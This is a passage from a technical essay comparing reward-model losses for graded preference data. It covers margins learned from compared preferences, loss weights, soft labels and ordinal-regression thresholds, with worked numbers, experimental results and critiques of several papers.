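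Pairwise votes never compare responses to different prompts, so they cannot show whether a reward gap of 2 between two poems reflects as strong a preference as a gap of 2 between two programs. A judgement that one of these preferences is stronger than the other compares the two gaps directly.

The method uses the gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

Loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

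During training, the software treats Δ_weak as a constant by computing its value but passing no gradient through it, an operation called stop-gradient. Without this step, training would push equally to raise Δ_strong and to lower Δ_weak. It would keep lowering Δ_weak past zero, at which point the model would prefer D to C, contradicting the annotator. The loss cannot prevent this because it depends only on the difference between the two gaps. With stop-gradient, the weaker pair only sets a target for the stronger one.

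With both gradients active, the formula is a Bradley-Terry model of which preference is stronger, and its loss would fit the judges' votes properly. Stopping the gradient loses that fit. A developer could keep both gradients active and add the plain loss for both pairs to protect the order within each pair. Chittepu and colleagues do not list this variant among the methods they compare.

A margin taken from the model can also grow uncontrollably. Each gap has to exceed a weaker gap, which has to exceed a still weaker one, so widening any of them raises the target for others. Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode, so they limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model. They use DPO with β = 0.1, where even a margin of 1 corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in the relative probability of the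 two responses.

In their main experiment, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs in which language models had scored every response. They derived 120,000 judgements of relative strength from the score differences and tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In iterative sampling, every preference is compared with two weaker ones, so all preferences get equal training. In random sampling, preferences are paired at random, so strong ones are more often the stronger side and get more training.

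The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The win rates against plain DPO come from UltraRM, a larger reward model. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare the answers with a reference system's, and corrects for length.

| Training | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
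| True score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

A fixed margin barely improves accuracy, which suggests that a margin has to vary with the pair to be useful. Random sampling gives the best language model, but its lead in win rate over the true score differences is within the error bars. Margins inferred from comparisons seem to work about as well as margins from exact scores. The win rates may be somewhat unreliable, because UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts. The larger Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with win rates of 63% for random sampling and 59% for the true score differences.

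With iterative sampling, reward accuracy is about eight points higher than with any other method, but the resulting language model is worse than with random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues explain that iterative sampling gets more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones. Reward accuracy counts every pair equally, so the many weak pairs outweigh the few strong ones, even though mistakes on strong pairs do more damage to the language model's answers.

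Their noise tests raise doubts about where the gains come from. In one test, they flipped the strength judgements at random with a probability of up to 50%. At 50%, the judgements contain no information about strength, yet the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, so its advantage in accuracy can't depend on knowing which preferences are stronger. The win rates fell, however, which suggests that strength information helps generation.

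A second test contradicts that. It made errors more likely when two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, two preferences whose score differences were 2 points apart had only a 53% chance of being ordered correctly. Random sampling still won 59% of comparisons with plain DPO, more than at the lowest noise level (56%) but less than in the main experiment (62.4%). Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could equally mean that much of the benefit comes from having a varying margin of roughly the right size, regardless of whether the judgements are correct.

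### Extra training as an explanation

The compared-preference models also train on twice as many examples as the others. To check whether this explains the results, Chittepu and colleagues gave the baselines a second pass over the data. The win rate for true score differences fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, and no baseline reached 62.4%, so extra training does not explain the results on the full dataset.

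Extra training remains a likely explanation for the gain on small datasets, where the paper reports its largest improvement. With 7,500 preferences, random sampling reached a win rate of 77%, compared with 60% for the true score differences. But it used four strength judgements per preference, which meant four times as many training steps. With one judgement per preference and the same amount of training, it reached only 57%. Additional passes are also most likely to help the baselines on small datasets, but the check with a second pass covered only the full dataset.

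The same concern applies to the most realistic experiment, where the model with compared preferences again trained on about twice as many examples. GPT-4.1-mini made the strength judgements for 5,000 preferences. The model using random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the model using the true score differences won 56.9%. On RewardBench, all methods scored between 73.1% and 73.8%.

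None of these experiments used human strength judgements, so the claim that people find them more natural than grades is untested. A judge has to read two prompts and four responses, then decide whether, say, one poem beats another by more than one program beats another. That may be harder than choosing between "better" and "slightly better".

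## How do loss weights and soft labels use a grade differently?

A margin changes how large the gap between the two rewards must be before the loss becomes small. NVIDIA's HelpSteer team instead used the grade to set how much each pair counts in training, and Apple used it to set the training label's probability that the preferred response wins.

### Counting a pair several times

Wang and colleagues moved the number m from inside the logistic function to the front of the loss:

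Loss = −m log σ(Δ)

For HelpSteer2-Preference, the weight m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This gives the same total loss as unweighted training on a dataset that contains every "better" pair twice and every "much better" pair three times, and Wang and colleagues describe the weight as a kind of repeated sampling. Training would differ a little, because a pair repeated three times contributes to three separate updates, with the model changing between them, whereas a weighted pair produces one large update.

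About 43% of the training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference are labeled "slightly better", but they carry only 20–27% of the total weight, depending on how the rest divide between "better" and "much better". A pair whose annotations average to zero would get a weight of zero, so it would contribute nothing to the scaled loss even if Wang and colleagues had not removed it.

A loss weight of m multiplies the push by m at every gap, making it m(1 − σ(Δ)). If all annotators of a pair give the same grade, the weight multiplies the votes for both responses equally and doesn't change the best gap. When 75% of them prefer response A, the best gap is 1.10 whether they all say "slightly better" or all say "much better", compared with 3.70 for a margin of 3. The best gap is therefore still the log-odds of the votes, as long as both sides use the same grades.

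Grades still affect the gaps in practice, because developers stop training early. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the gaps of two pairs independently, starting from zero, and the votes on each pair are unanimous. By the time the "slightly better" pair reaches a gap of 1, the "much better" pair has reached about 2. In a real network, the pairs also share parameters, so improving the fit to one can worsen the fit to another. When the network can't rank every pair correctly, the scaled loss favours the pairs with larger weights.

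Weighting the loss by grade helps if strong grades are more reliable. Wang and colleagues expect annotators to make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. If so, low weights on slight preferences limit the effect of those mistakes. But a mistaken "much better" label has three times the effect of a mistaken "slightly better" one.

### Why the size of the loss can mislead

Wang and colleagues argue for weights over margins by comparing the losses at several gaps. In two of their cases, annotators graded the pair "much better", but the reward model ranks one pair correctly, with a gap of 1, and the other incorrectly, with a gap of −3. The table adds the push on the gap in each case.

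| | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1: loss | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Δ = 1: push | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Δ = −3: loss | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |
| Δ = −3: push | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss is 2.13 at a gap of 1, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from correct predictions. For this pair, the margin does the opposite and pushes the gap further in the right direction. It can do harm only if widening this gap makes the model rank other pairs worse.

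Training follows the gradient, so gradient sizes are more informative than loss values. On the correctly ranked pair, the gradients are almost the same size, 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, even though the margin loss is more than twice the scaled loss. On the badly ranked pair, the scaled loss is only about 50% higher than the margin loss, but its gradient is nearly three times as large.

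Under the scaled loss, the badly ranked pair gets 3.5 times the push of the correctly ranked one, as it does under the plain loss. With the margin, it gets only 1.1 times the push. A weight therefore keeps the plain loss's concentration on mistakes, while a large margin mostly removes it, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion holds up better than their reason for it.

### Turning a grade into a probability

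Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Apple's approach in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a report on the language models behind the writing tools and similar features on Apple's devices. Annotators marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The developers assigned each grade a target probability p that the preferred response wins, and put it into the loss as a soft label:

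Loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

With a soft label p, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is p − σ(Δ). It is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so each grade has a finite target gap of log(p/(1 − p)).

| Grade | Target probability | Target gap | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
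| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Beyond the target, the push turns negative and narrows the gap again. Neither a margin nor a weight can do this.

A soft label is equivalent to a mixture of a win and a tie. The formula can be rearranged into the plain loss for a win, weighted by 2p − 1, plus the loss for an evenly split tie, weighted by 2(1 − p). "Significantly better" is 90% win and 10% tie, while "negligibly better" is 30% win and 70% tie. Apple's grades don't include a tie, but the loss treats the weakest grade as mostly a tie. If evenly split ties keep a language model closer to its reference copy, as they did in the translation experiments, weak soft labels should have some of the same effect.

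The ceiling changes the outcome for the superfluous sentence (99 votes to 1, all graded "slightly better") and the serious error (80 votes to 20, all graded "significantly better").

| Loss | Gap for the superfluous sentence | Gap for the serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

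Only the soft labels give the serious error the wider reward gap, and the difference is small. The resulting predictions no longer match the votes, since a response that 99% of annotators chose gets a predicted win probability of about 75%. This makes the reward model worse at predicting what the next annotator will choose, but it is probably an improvement for reinforcement learning, because the gap sets how much the language model gains by avoiding each fault.

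Unlike the margin loss, soft labels can't fit chains of strong preferences. If A is rated significantly better than B, B significantly better than C, and A significantly better than C, all three reward gaps have a target of 2.94. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the best compromise is 2.31 for each of those and 4.62 for the gap between A and C.

Gunter and colleagues report that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but their account of the reward model gives no figures for the comparison. Their reward model also learned from ratings of each response on its own. Annotators rated whether a response had major, minor or no issues with instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness, and whether it was too long, too short or about right. Four extra outputs of the network predicted these ratings, and the developers added the prediction errors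 to the loss. Gunter and colleagues credit the extra outputs with improving accuracy. They don't say whether the margin model in the comparison had them too, so it is hard to tell how much of Apple's result is due to the soft labels. Apple kept a similar loss for its next generation of models, according to the follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

### What would make 0.75 the right number?

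Afsharrad and colleagues call the target probabilities arbitrary, and Apple did choose them by hand. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) interpret the label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response, which would make one value correct. Annotation guidelines could then define "slightly better" to mean that about 75% of people would prefer the response, and the correct Bradley-Terry gap would be 1.10.

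The assumption is only that, for any given pair, the annotators' labels average out to the true share, so individual annotators don't have to estimate it accurately. Liu, Pan and colleagues defend this assumption with the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that the average of many people's guesses can be accurate even when most of the guesses are not.

Under this assumption, graded labels are statistically better than plain votes. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the label's average. Graded labels and plain votes with the same average therefore have the same expected loss and the same best reward model, but graded labels vary less around that average.

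Suppose that 75% of people prefer the first response. A plain vote is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so it has a variance of 0.1875. If annotators can also answer 0.5, half of them might answer 1 and half 0.5. The average is still 0.75, but the variance falls to 0.0625, so a third as many labels give an equally precise estimate of the gap. If the scale includes 0.75 and everyone uses it, a single label is enough.

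Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of models can fit pure noise. The lower the complexity, the less a model's performance can drop between the training data and new data.

The assumption is harder to meet with graded labels than with votes. When annotators vote, they only have to report their own preference, and if they are a fair sample of the population, their votes average to the true share. To grade in the way that Liu, Pan and colleagues need, they have to know what other people prefer. Collecting more data averages out errors that differ between annotators, but not errors they share. If annotators overestimate how many people share their taste, every label is too far from 0.5 and the fitted gaps are too wide.

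Existing grades are often defined in ways that violate the assumption. The HelpSteer guidelines require "slightly better" for the two answers about the capital of Australia, but under the crowd interpretation the shorter answer's label should be close to 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues simulated their graded labels from a reward model, so their experiments can't show how much this matters.

Ordinary annotation can also count the same disagreement twice. Suppose again that 75% of people prefer A, and that every annotator labels their own favourite "slightly better". Three quarters of the labels are then 0.75 and one quarter are 0.25, so they average 0.625, which gives a gap of 0.51 instead of 1.10. The gap would be 1.10 only if the annotators who prefer B labelled A "slightly better" to reflect the majority's preference.

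Apple's targets may have this problem. If they were accurate population shares, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about the winner in 10% of "significantly better" pairs and 46% of "negligibly better" pairs, or about 30% overall if all four grades were equally common. The 2025 report found that human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data it sampled, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. The comparison is loose, because the later data includes images and the graders' differences may include differences in grade, but it suggests that the targets are about the right size. If so, the votes already contain the disagreement, and the plain loss would learn it from them. Adding soft labels then narrows the four gaps from 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 to 2.25, 1.07, 0.51 and 0.18, with the largest proportional reduction for the weakest grade.

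A developer can avoid the double count by asking only one question and matching the loss to it. The loss should treat answers to "Which do you prefer?" as plain votes and answers to "What share of people would prefer this one?" as soft labels.

### When a minority feels strongly

The losses differ most when the two sides of a disagreement use different grades. Suppose that response A contains a joke and response B is the same answer without it. Of the annotators, 60% enjoy the joke and call A slightly better, while 40% find it offensive and call B significantly better. If every vote enters training as a separate example, the losses give these results:

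| Loss | Total push for A at Δ = 0 | Total push for B at Δ = 0 | Fitted gap in favour of A | Share the minority needs to prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 | 50% |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 | +0.40 | 43% |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 36% |

The plain loss counts every vote the same, so the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) and the majority's preferred response scores higher. The scaled loss counts each strong vote as three weak ones, which gives the minority a total weight of 1.2 against the majority's 0.6. The gap becomes log(0.6/1.2), or −0.69, so a language model trained against this reward would learn to leave out the joke.

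Soft labels give the minority less influence than loss weights do. The labels average 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47, just under one half, so B wins narrowly. A vote's pull on this average depends on how far its label lies from 0.5. A strong vote's label is 0.45 away and a weak vote's is 0.25 away, so a strong vote counts 1.8 times as much.

The margin hardly helps the minority. When the gap is zero, a vote with no margin contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5, and no margin can raise that above 1. A strong vote can therefore count at most twice as much as a weak one, so a minority of less than a third can never prevail, however large the margins. With margins of 1 and 3, a strong vote counts only 1.3 times as much, which isn't enough for a minority of 40%. The fitted gap of 0.40 is close to the plain loss's gap only by coincidence. If 80% of the annotators preferred A, the margin loss would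 give a gap of 2.11 and the plain loss 1.39.

The plain loss thus works like a majority vote, while the scaled loss comes close to adding up how much each person cares. As with the margin, annotators who always use the strongest grade gain influence. Under the scaled loss, they have three times as much influence as annotators who always choose "slightly better".

The numbers inside each loss matter as much as its form. If the developer gives strong votes a weight of 1.5 instead of 3, the fitted gap in the example is zero, and with any smaller weight the majority wins. Lowering the weight from 1.6 to 1.4 is therefore enough to make the trained model tell the joke. Raising the soft label for "slightly better" from 0.75 to 0.80 also brings the gap to zero. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should contribute two or three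 times the gradient of a weak one.

Reward accuracy can't settle the question either. If the test set records the majority's choice as correct, a loss that favors a minority with strong preferences will lower measured accuracy on such pairs, even if the developer wanted to favor that minority.

Developers often combine the annotations before computing the loss, so the loss doesn't reflect the disagreement between annotators. Suppose five HelpSteer annotators judge the joke, and three call A slightly better while two call B much better. HelpSteer averages only the three votes for A, so the label becomes "A is slightly better". Averaging all five would have made the label "B is slightly better". If there were only three annotators, and two called A slightly better while one called B much better, HelpSteer would exclude the pair from the dataset.

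After this filtering, the scaled loss can respond to a strong minority only across pairs. For example, similar jokes might win slightly in three of five pairs and lose badly in the other two. If the network can't distinguish the jokes, the weights have the same effect as in the table, and the reward model learns to penalize jokes.

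## Can the spacing between grades be learned from the data?

Developers set margins, loss weights and soft labels by hand. Training can't set them, because it could reduce each loss just by changing these values. Lowering a margin always reduces −log σ(Δ − m), so gradient descent would push every margin toward minus infinity. It would also shrink every loss weight to zero, and raise a grade's soft label to 1 whenever the average reward gap on that grade's pairs is positive. The spacing can be learned only if the model assigns a probability to every grade, so that making one grade more likely makes the others less likely.

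Afsharrad and colleagues get these probabilities from ordinal regression, the usual statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

### Cutting the gap scale into intervals

Their main version is the ordered logit model. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator perceives the reward gap Δ as Δ + ε, where ε is a standard logistic error. Six thresholds, ζ₋₃, ζ₋₂, ζ₋₁, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, cut the scale into seven intervals, and the annotator gives the grade of the interval that contains the perceived gap. The grades run from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better") and rate the first response relative to the second, so a developer has to flip the sign of HelpSteer's labels. There is no ζ₀ because "equal" is the interval between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁.

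The perceived gap exceeds a threshold ζ with probability σ(Δ − ζ). If a grade's interval runs from a to b, then:

P(grade) = σ(Δ − a) − σ(Δ − b)

For the top grade, b is infinite, so the second term is zero. For the bottom grade, the first term is 1. The loss is −log P of the grade the annotator chose.

Take thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, chosen only for illustration, and a reward gap of 1:

| Grade | Interval | Probability | Loss | Push on the gap |
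|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better (+3) | above 3 | 0.119 | 2.13 | +0.88 |
| Better (+2) | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 | 1.35 | +0.50 |
| Slightly better (+1) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| Equal (0) | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| Slightly worse (−1) | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 | 2.24 | −0.74 |
| Worse (−2) | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 | 2.85 | −0.91 |
| Much worse (−3) | below −3 | 0.018 | 4.02 | −0.98 |

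The push is the total probability of all lower grades minus the total probability of all higher ones. For a grade with two finite ends, these totals are equal when the gap is at the midpoint of the interval, which is why "slightly better" exerts no push at a gap of 1. The label widens a gap below the midpoint and narrows one above it. "Much better" has no higher grade, so it always widens the gap, though more weakly as the gap grows.

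Every grade except the strongest therefore limits how large the fitted gap can get. This suits the two earlier test cases, the superfluous sentence (99 votes to 1, all "slightly better") and the serious error (80 votes to 20, all in the top grade). With these thresholds, the fitted gap is 1.0 for the superfluous sentence and 4.1 for the serious error, which puts the serious error much further ahead than soft labels do.

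The model still fits the votes on the superfluous sentence poorly. At a gap of 1.0, it predicts that about 62% of annotators will prefer the shorter answer, 20% will call a tie and 18% will prefer the longer one, but 99% actually prefer the shorter one. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair.

Minorities with strong preferences also gain influence here. In the joke example, where 60% find the response with the joke slightly better and 40% find it much worse, the gap settles at −0.51 and the joke loses. Such a minority wins once it reaches 32%, compared with 36% under Apple's soft labels and 25% under the loss weights. Unlike with those two methods, nobody has to choose how much a strong vote counts, because the thresholds determine it.

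### Where the spacing comes from

The log-odds that an annotator gives grade k or higher are Δ − ζₖ. Subtracting these log-odds for two grades on the same pair cancels the reward gap Δ and leaves the distance between the two thresholds. In the table, 62% of annotators give at least "slightly better" and 38% give at least "better". The log-odds of those shares are 0.5 and −0.5, so the "slightly better" interval has a width of 1.

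The model assumes that the gap between the thresholds for "slightly better" and "better" is the same for every pair, and a developer with many votes per pair can test this. If the threshold for "better" is 1 above the threshold for "slightly better" on code but 2 above it on poetry, no single set of thresholds fits both.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted this model to a seven-grade dataset from an experiment published in 1958. In the experiment, 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in all ten pairings. They could express a strong, moderate or mild preference either way, or no preference. The fitted thresholds were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40.

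These are not evenly spaced. "Moderate" covers 1.57 units and "mild" only 0.46, so a developer who spaced the grades evenly, as Meta did with its margins, would have misjudged how these secretaries used their scale. The model fits well. It predicts 11.6 strong preferences for the best ribbon over the worst, a pair with a gap of 1.94, and there were 12.

The estimate is harder for reward models because most pairs have only one label. The network has to infer the gap between two responses from similar pairs, and its errors look like annotator noise. Because the statistical model fixes the size of the noise, the learned gaps and thresholds will be too narrow if the network predicts poorly and too wide if it has memorized its training pairs. The absolute positions of the thresholds therefore depend on the network and the length of training as well as on the annotators. Averaging annotations,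 as HelpSteer does, also removes some of the noise, so thresholds fitted to its labels don't describe a single annotator.

### Symmetric or separate thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues try a symmetric version, which sets ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ and learns three numbers, and a version that learns all six thresholds separately. They prove that if annotators behave symmetrically, the thresholds must be symmetric too. For example, the top grade's probability at a gap of Δ is σ(Δ − ζ₃), and the bottom grade's probability at −Δ is σ(ζ₋₃ + Δ). Symmetric behavior makes these equal at every gap, so ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃.

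Afsharrad and colleagues argue for separate thresholds because people may be more reluctant to endorse a response strongly than to criticize one strongly, citing loss aversion and negativity bias. This argument is weak for pairwise labels, because "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same judgement. Separate thresholds make a difference only if annotators treat the response shown first differently from the one shown second. Agresti handles that more simply, with one extra parameter that shifts all the thresholds in the same direction. In the benchmarks of Afsharrad and colleagues, symmetric thresholds usually did better.

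The thresholds also have to stay in order during training, since an interval whose lower end lies above its upper end would have a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore don't train the thresholds directly. They train three unrestricted numbers α₁, α₂ and α₃ and compute:

ζ₁ = e^α₁, ζ₂ = ζ₁ + e^α₂, ζ₃ = ζ₂ + e^α₃

Exponentials are always positive, so each threshold stays above the one before it throughout training. The thresholds in the table correspond to α values of −0.69, 0 and 0.41. In the version with separate thresholds, the lowest can take any value, and each of the five above it equals the previous threshold plus an exponential.

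If an α becomes very negative, two thresholds nearly coincide, which can cause numerical problems. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, in which a decision-maker expresses preference strength by a number of cards, avoids this by giving every step a minimum size. For reward models, a minimum size for the first step would be a mistake if the data contain no ties, because training should then move ζ₁ toward zero, just as it moves the Rao-Kupper model toward Bradley-Terry on forced-choice data.

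### When the model sorts the data perfectly

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's reward gap falls inside the interval for its grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best.

For example, suppose a pair labelled "better" has a gap of 2, and the interval for that label runs from 1.5 to 3. The label's probability is 0.35 and the loss is 1.04. Doubling the gap and both ends of the interval reduces the loss to 0.49, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to below 0.01. The loss falls because the noise stays the same size and becomes negligible relative to the larger scale.

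As with the plain loss, disagreement between annotators keeps the scale from growing without limit, because stretching it increases the loss on every wrongly sorted pair in proportion. Agresti needed no special measures to stop the growth, since no set of five scores could reproduce every judgment of 30 secretaries. A large network can come much closer to reproducing all of its training labels. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes over the data, while Touvron and colleagues and Wang and colleagues stopped after one. In one run, Afsharrad and colleagues' model put about 85% of its training pairs in the right interval. Without special measures, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training.

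They add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Once the thresholds stop growing, the rewards do too, because scaling up the rewards alone would push most gaps out of their intervals. Training remained unstable with λ below 0.1, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The best values were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

The penalty does not guarantee a finite best solution for the outermost grades, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. If a dataset has only one pair, labelled "much better", the loss on it is −log σ(Δ − ζ₃), which falls whenever the gap Δ rises. The penalty contains only the thresholds, so however strong it is, a wider gap is always slightly better. In their runs, the average rewards levelled off at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen training responses and −2 to −4 for rejected ones. That is reassuring about the averages,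 but the growth is slow enough that eight passes might not reveal it, and other pairs that share the same weights hold it back. A small penalty on the rewards themselves would guarantee a finite best solution.

The penalty also partly decides the spacing the method is supposed to learn. Squaring makes it pull hardest on the outer thresholds, so it narrows the strong grades more than the weak ones. The size of this effect depends on how often the penalty is added, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The stated objective adds it once to the total loss over the dataset, while the training algorithm adds it in every batch. With HelpSteer2's 8,677 training pairs and batches of 64, adding it in every batch makes the penalty about 136 times as strong if the code sums the losses in a batch, and nearly 8,700 times if it averages them.

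If all pairs are evenly matched and annotators choose a tie half the time, with win and loss as the other possible answers, the correct threshold is log 3, or 1.10. With averaged losses and a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the learned threshold is 0.73, which implies a tie rate of 35%. With λ = 1, it falls to 0.32, for a tie rate of 16%. If the code adds the penalty only once to the whole dataset, the threshold hardly changes.

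So Afsharrad and colleagues have replaced several hand-picked numbers with one, λ. This is still an improvement, because λ can stay the same when a dataset adds or redefines a grade, and a developer can tune a single number on held-out pairs. But training is less smooth than with a fixed margin. At λ = 0.1, the thresholds stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped, and this was most pronounced for the outer thresholds. Rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from those periods when selecting models.

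### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also adapt the all-threshold loss, which Jason Rennie and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2005 for ordered labels in general. It adds up six ordinary logistic losses, one for each threshold, based on whether the gap lies on the correct side, and doesn't describe how annotators behave. A threshold that should lie below the gap contributes −log σ(Δ − ζ), and one that should lie above it contributes −log σ(ζ − Δ).

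The printed formula assigns the wrong intervals to the positive grades, though the negative grades are right. It places threshold l below the gap when l is less than the grade z, and above it otherwise. For "equal" (z = 0), this correctly puts the gap between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁. But "slightly better" (z = 1) gets the same interval, "better" gets the interval that belongs to "slightly better", and no label corresponds to a gap above ζ₃. The error occurs because the thresholds skip ζ₀, which an ordinary numbered scale would include.

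Under the corrected rule, threshold l belongs below the gap if l < z, or if l = z and z is positive. "Slightly better" then has four thresholds below it and two above. The theorem about perfectly sorted data and the proof of symmetry contain the same error, but both conclusions hold once the intervals are corrected. The ordered logit formula does not have this error. If the code followed the printed all-threshold formula, we can learn little from its results about the loss that Afsharrad and colleagues meant to test.

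With the correction, the push equals the recorded grade minus the average grade that the ordered logit model would predict with the same thresholds. In the worked example the predicted average is 0.84, so "much better" pushes the gap up by 2.16 and "much worse" pushes it down by 3.84. The ordered logit push never exceeds 1, so a single careless "much worse" on a good response pushes the gap down about four times as hard under the all-threshold loss as under ordered logit.

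There is a simpler relative, the immediate-threshold loss, which uses only the two ends of the correct interval. Afsharrad and colleagues leave it out because Rennie and Srebro found that it performed worse than the all-threshold loss. It is closer to their own preferred method than this suggests, since the ordered logit loss for an interval from a to b splits into:

−log σ(Δ − a) − log σ(b − Δ) − log(1 − e^(a − b))

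The first two terms are the immediate-threshold loss. The third doesn't depend on the gap, so for given thresholds the two losses train the rewards in the same way. The third term affects only the thresholds, and it keeps neighbouring ones apart because it becomes infinite as the interval between them closes.

### How the earlier losses fit in

The ordered logit model with three grades and thresholds at −α and α is exactly the Rao-Kupper model, where the middle interval represents a tie.

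The margin loss uses the same thresholds, but if m is the lower end of the given grade's interval, −log σ(Δ − m) is minus the log probability of that grade or a stronger one. In the worked example, an annotator gives exactly "slightly better" with probability 0.245 and at least "slightly better" with probability 0.622. The first probability falls when the gap grows past 1, because stronger grades become more likely, while the second keeps rising, so the margin loss puts no upper limit on the gap. Meta's loss is thus the ordered logit loss with every upper boundary removed. Without those boundaries, the margins can't be learned, because lowering a threshold always raises the probability of a grade at or above it.

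Soft labels do have ceilings, but Apple's numbers don't fit any ordered logit model. Apple's scale has no tie, so the range for "negligibly better" would have to start at zero. Its target gap of 0.62 would be the midpoint of that range, so the range would end at 1.24. "Slightly better" would then start at 1.24, but its target gap is only 1.10, which is outside its own range.

Davidson's model belongs to a different family, the adjacent-categories model, which Agresti's paper also develops. It compares each grade only with the next one up. In units that match Davidson's, every step up the scale adds Δ/2 to the log-odds:

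log( P(k + 1) / P(k) ) = Δ/2 − cₖ

The constants cₖ set how common each grade is. With three grades this is Davidson's model, as *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) also notes. With seven, getting from −k to +k takes 2k steps, so the odds of grade +k against grade −k are e^(kΔ). For the best and worst ribbons, Agresti estimated odds of 3.4 for a mild preference for the best against a mild preference for the worst. The odds for a moderate preference are the square of that, 11.5, and for a strong one the cube, 38.9. Cattelan (2012), in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, calls this model simpler to interpret than the one with thresholds, because its odds refer to single grades instead of groups of them.

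The push in the adjacent-categories model is half the difference between the recorded grade and the predicted average grade. Davidson's rule that a tie counts as half a win is the three-grade case. *G-Elo* (2020) applies the same model to sports ratings by sorting margins of victory into grades.

This brings NVIDIA's loss weights approximately into the family. At a gap of zero the predicted average grade is zero, so votes of "slightly better", "better" and "much better" push the gap wider with forces of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, exactly as in the scaled loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3. As the gap grows, a "slightly better" vote in the adjacent-categories model starts to narrow it once the predicted average exceeds 1, whereas a vote for the winner never narrows the gap under the scaled loss. Afsharrad and colleagues are right that no model of annotators produces the scaled loss as it stands, but the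 match at a gap of zero makes weights of 1, 2 and 3 less arbitrary than they look.

Agresti also estimated the weights from the data. With the strongest grade fixed at 3, the estimates were 1.93 for a mild preference and 2.32 for a moderate one, so a strong preference would count only about 1.6 times as much as a mild one. But the fit improved no more than would be expected by chance from adding two parameters. Three hundred comparisons were too few to distinguish these weights from 1, 2 and 3.

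The two families also fit the data about equally well. The standard measure of misfit was 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model and 49.8 for the ordered logit model, with 53 degrees of freedom each, which is a good fit for both. The choice probably matters more for a reward model, because the two losses respond differently when a wide gap in scores comes with a weak preference label.

### Is it the first principled framework?

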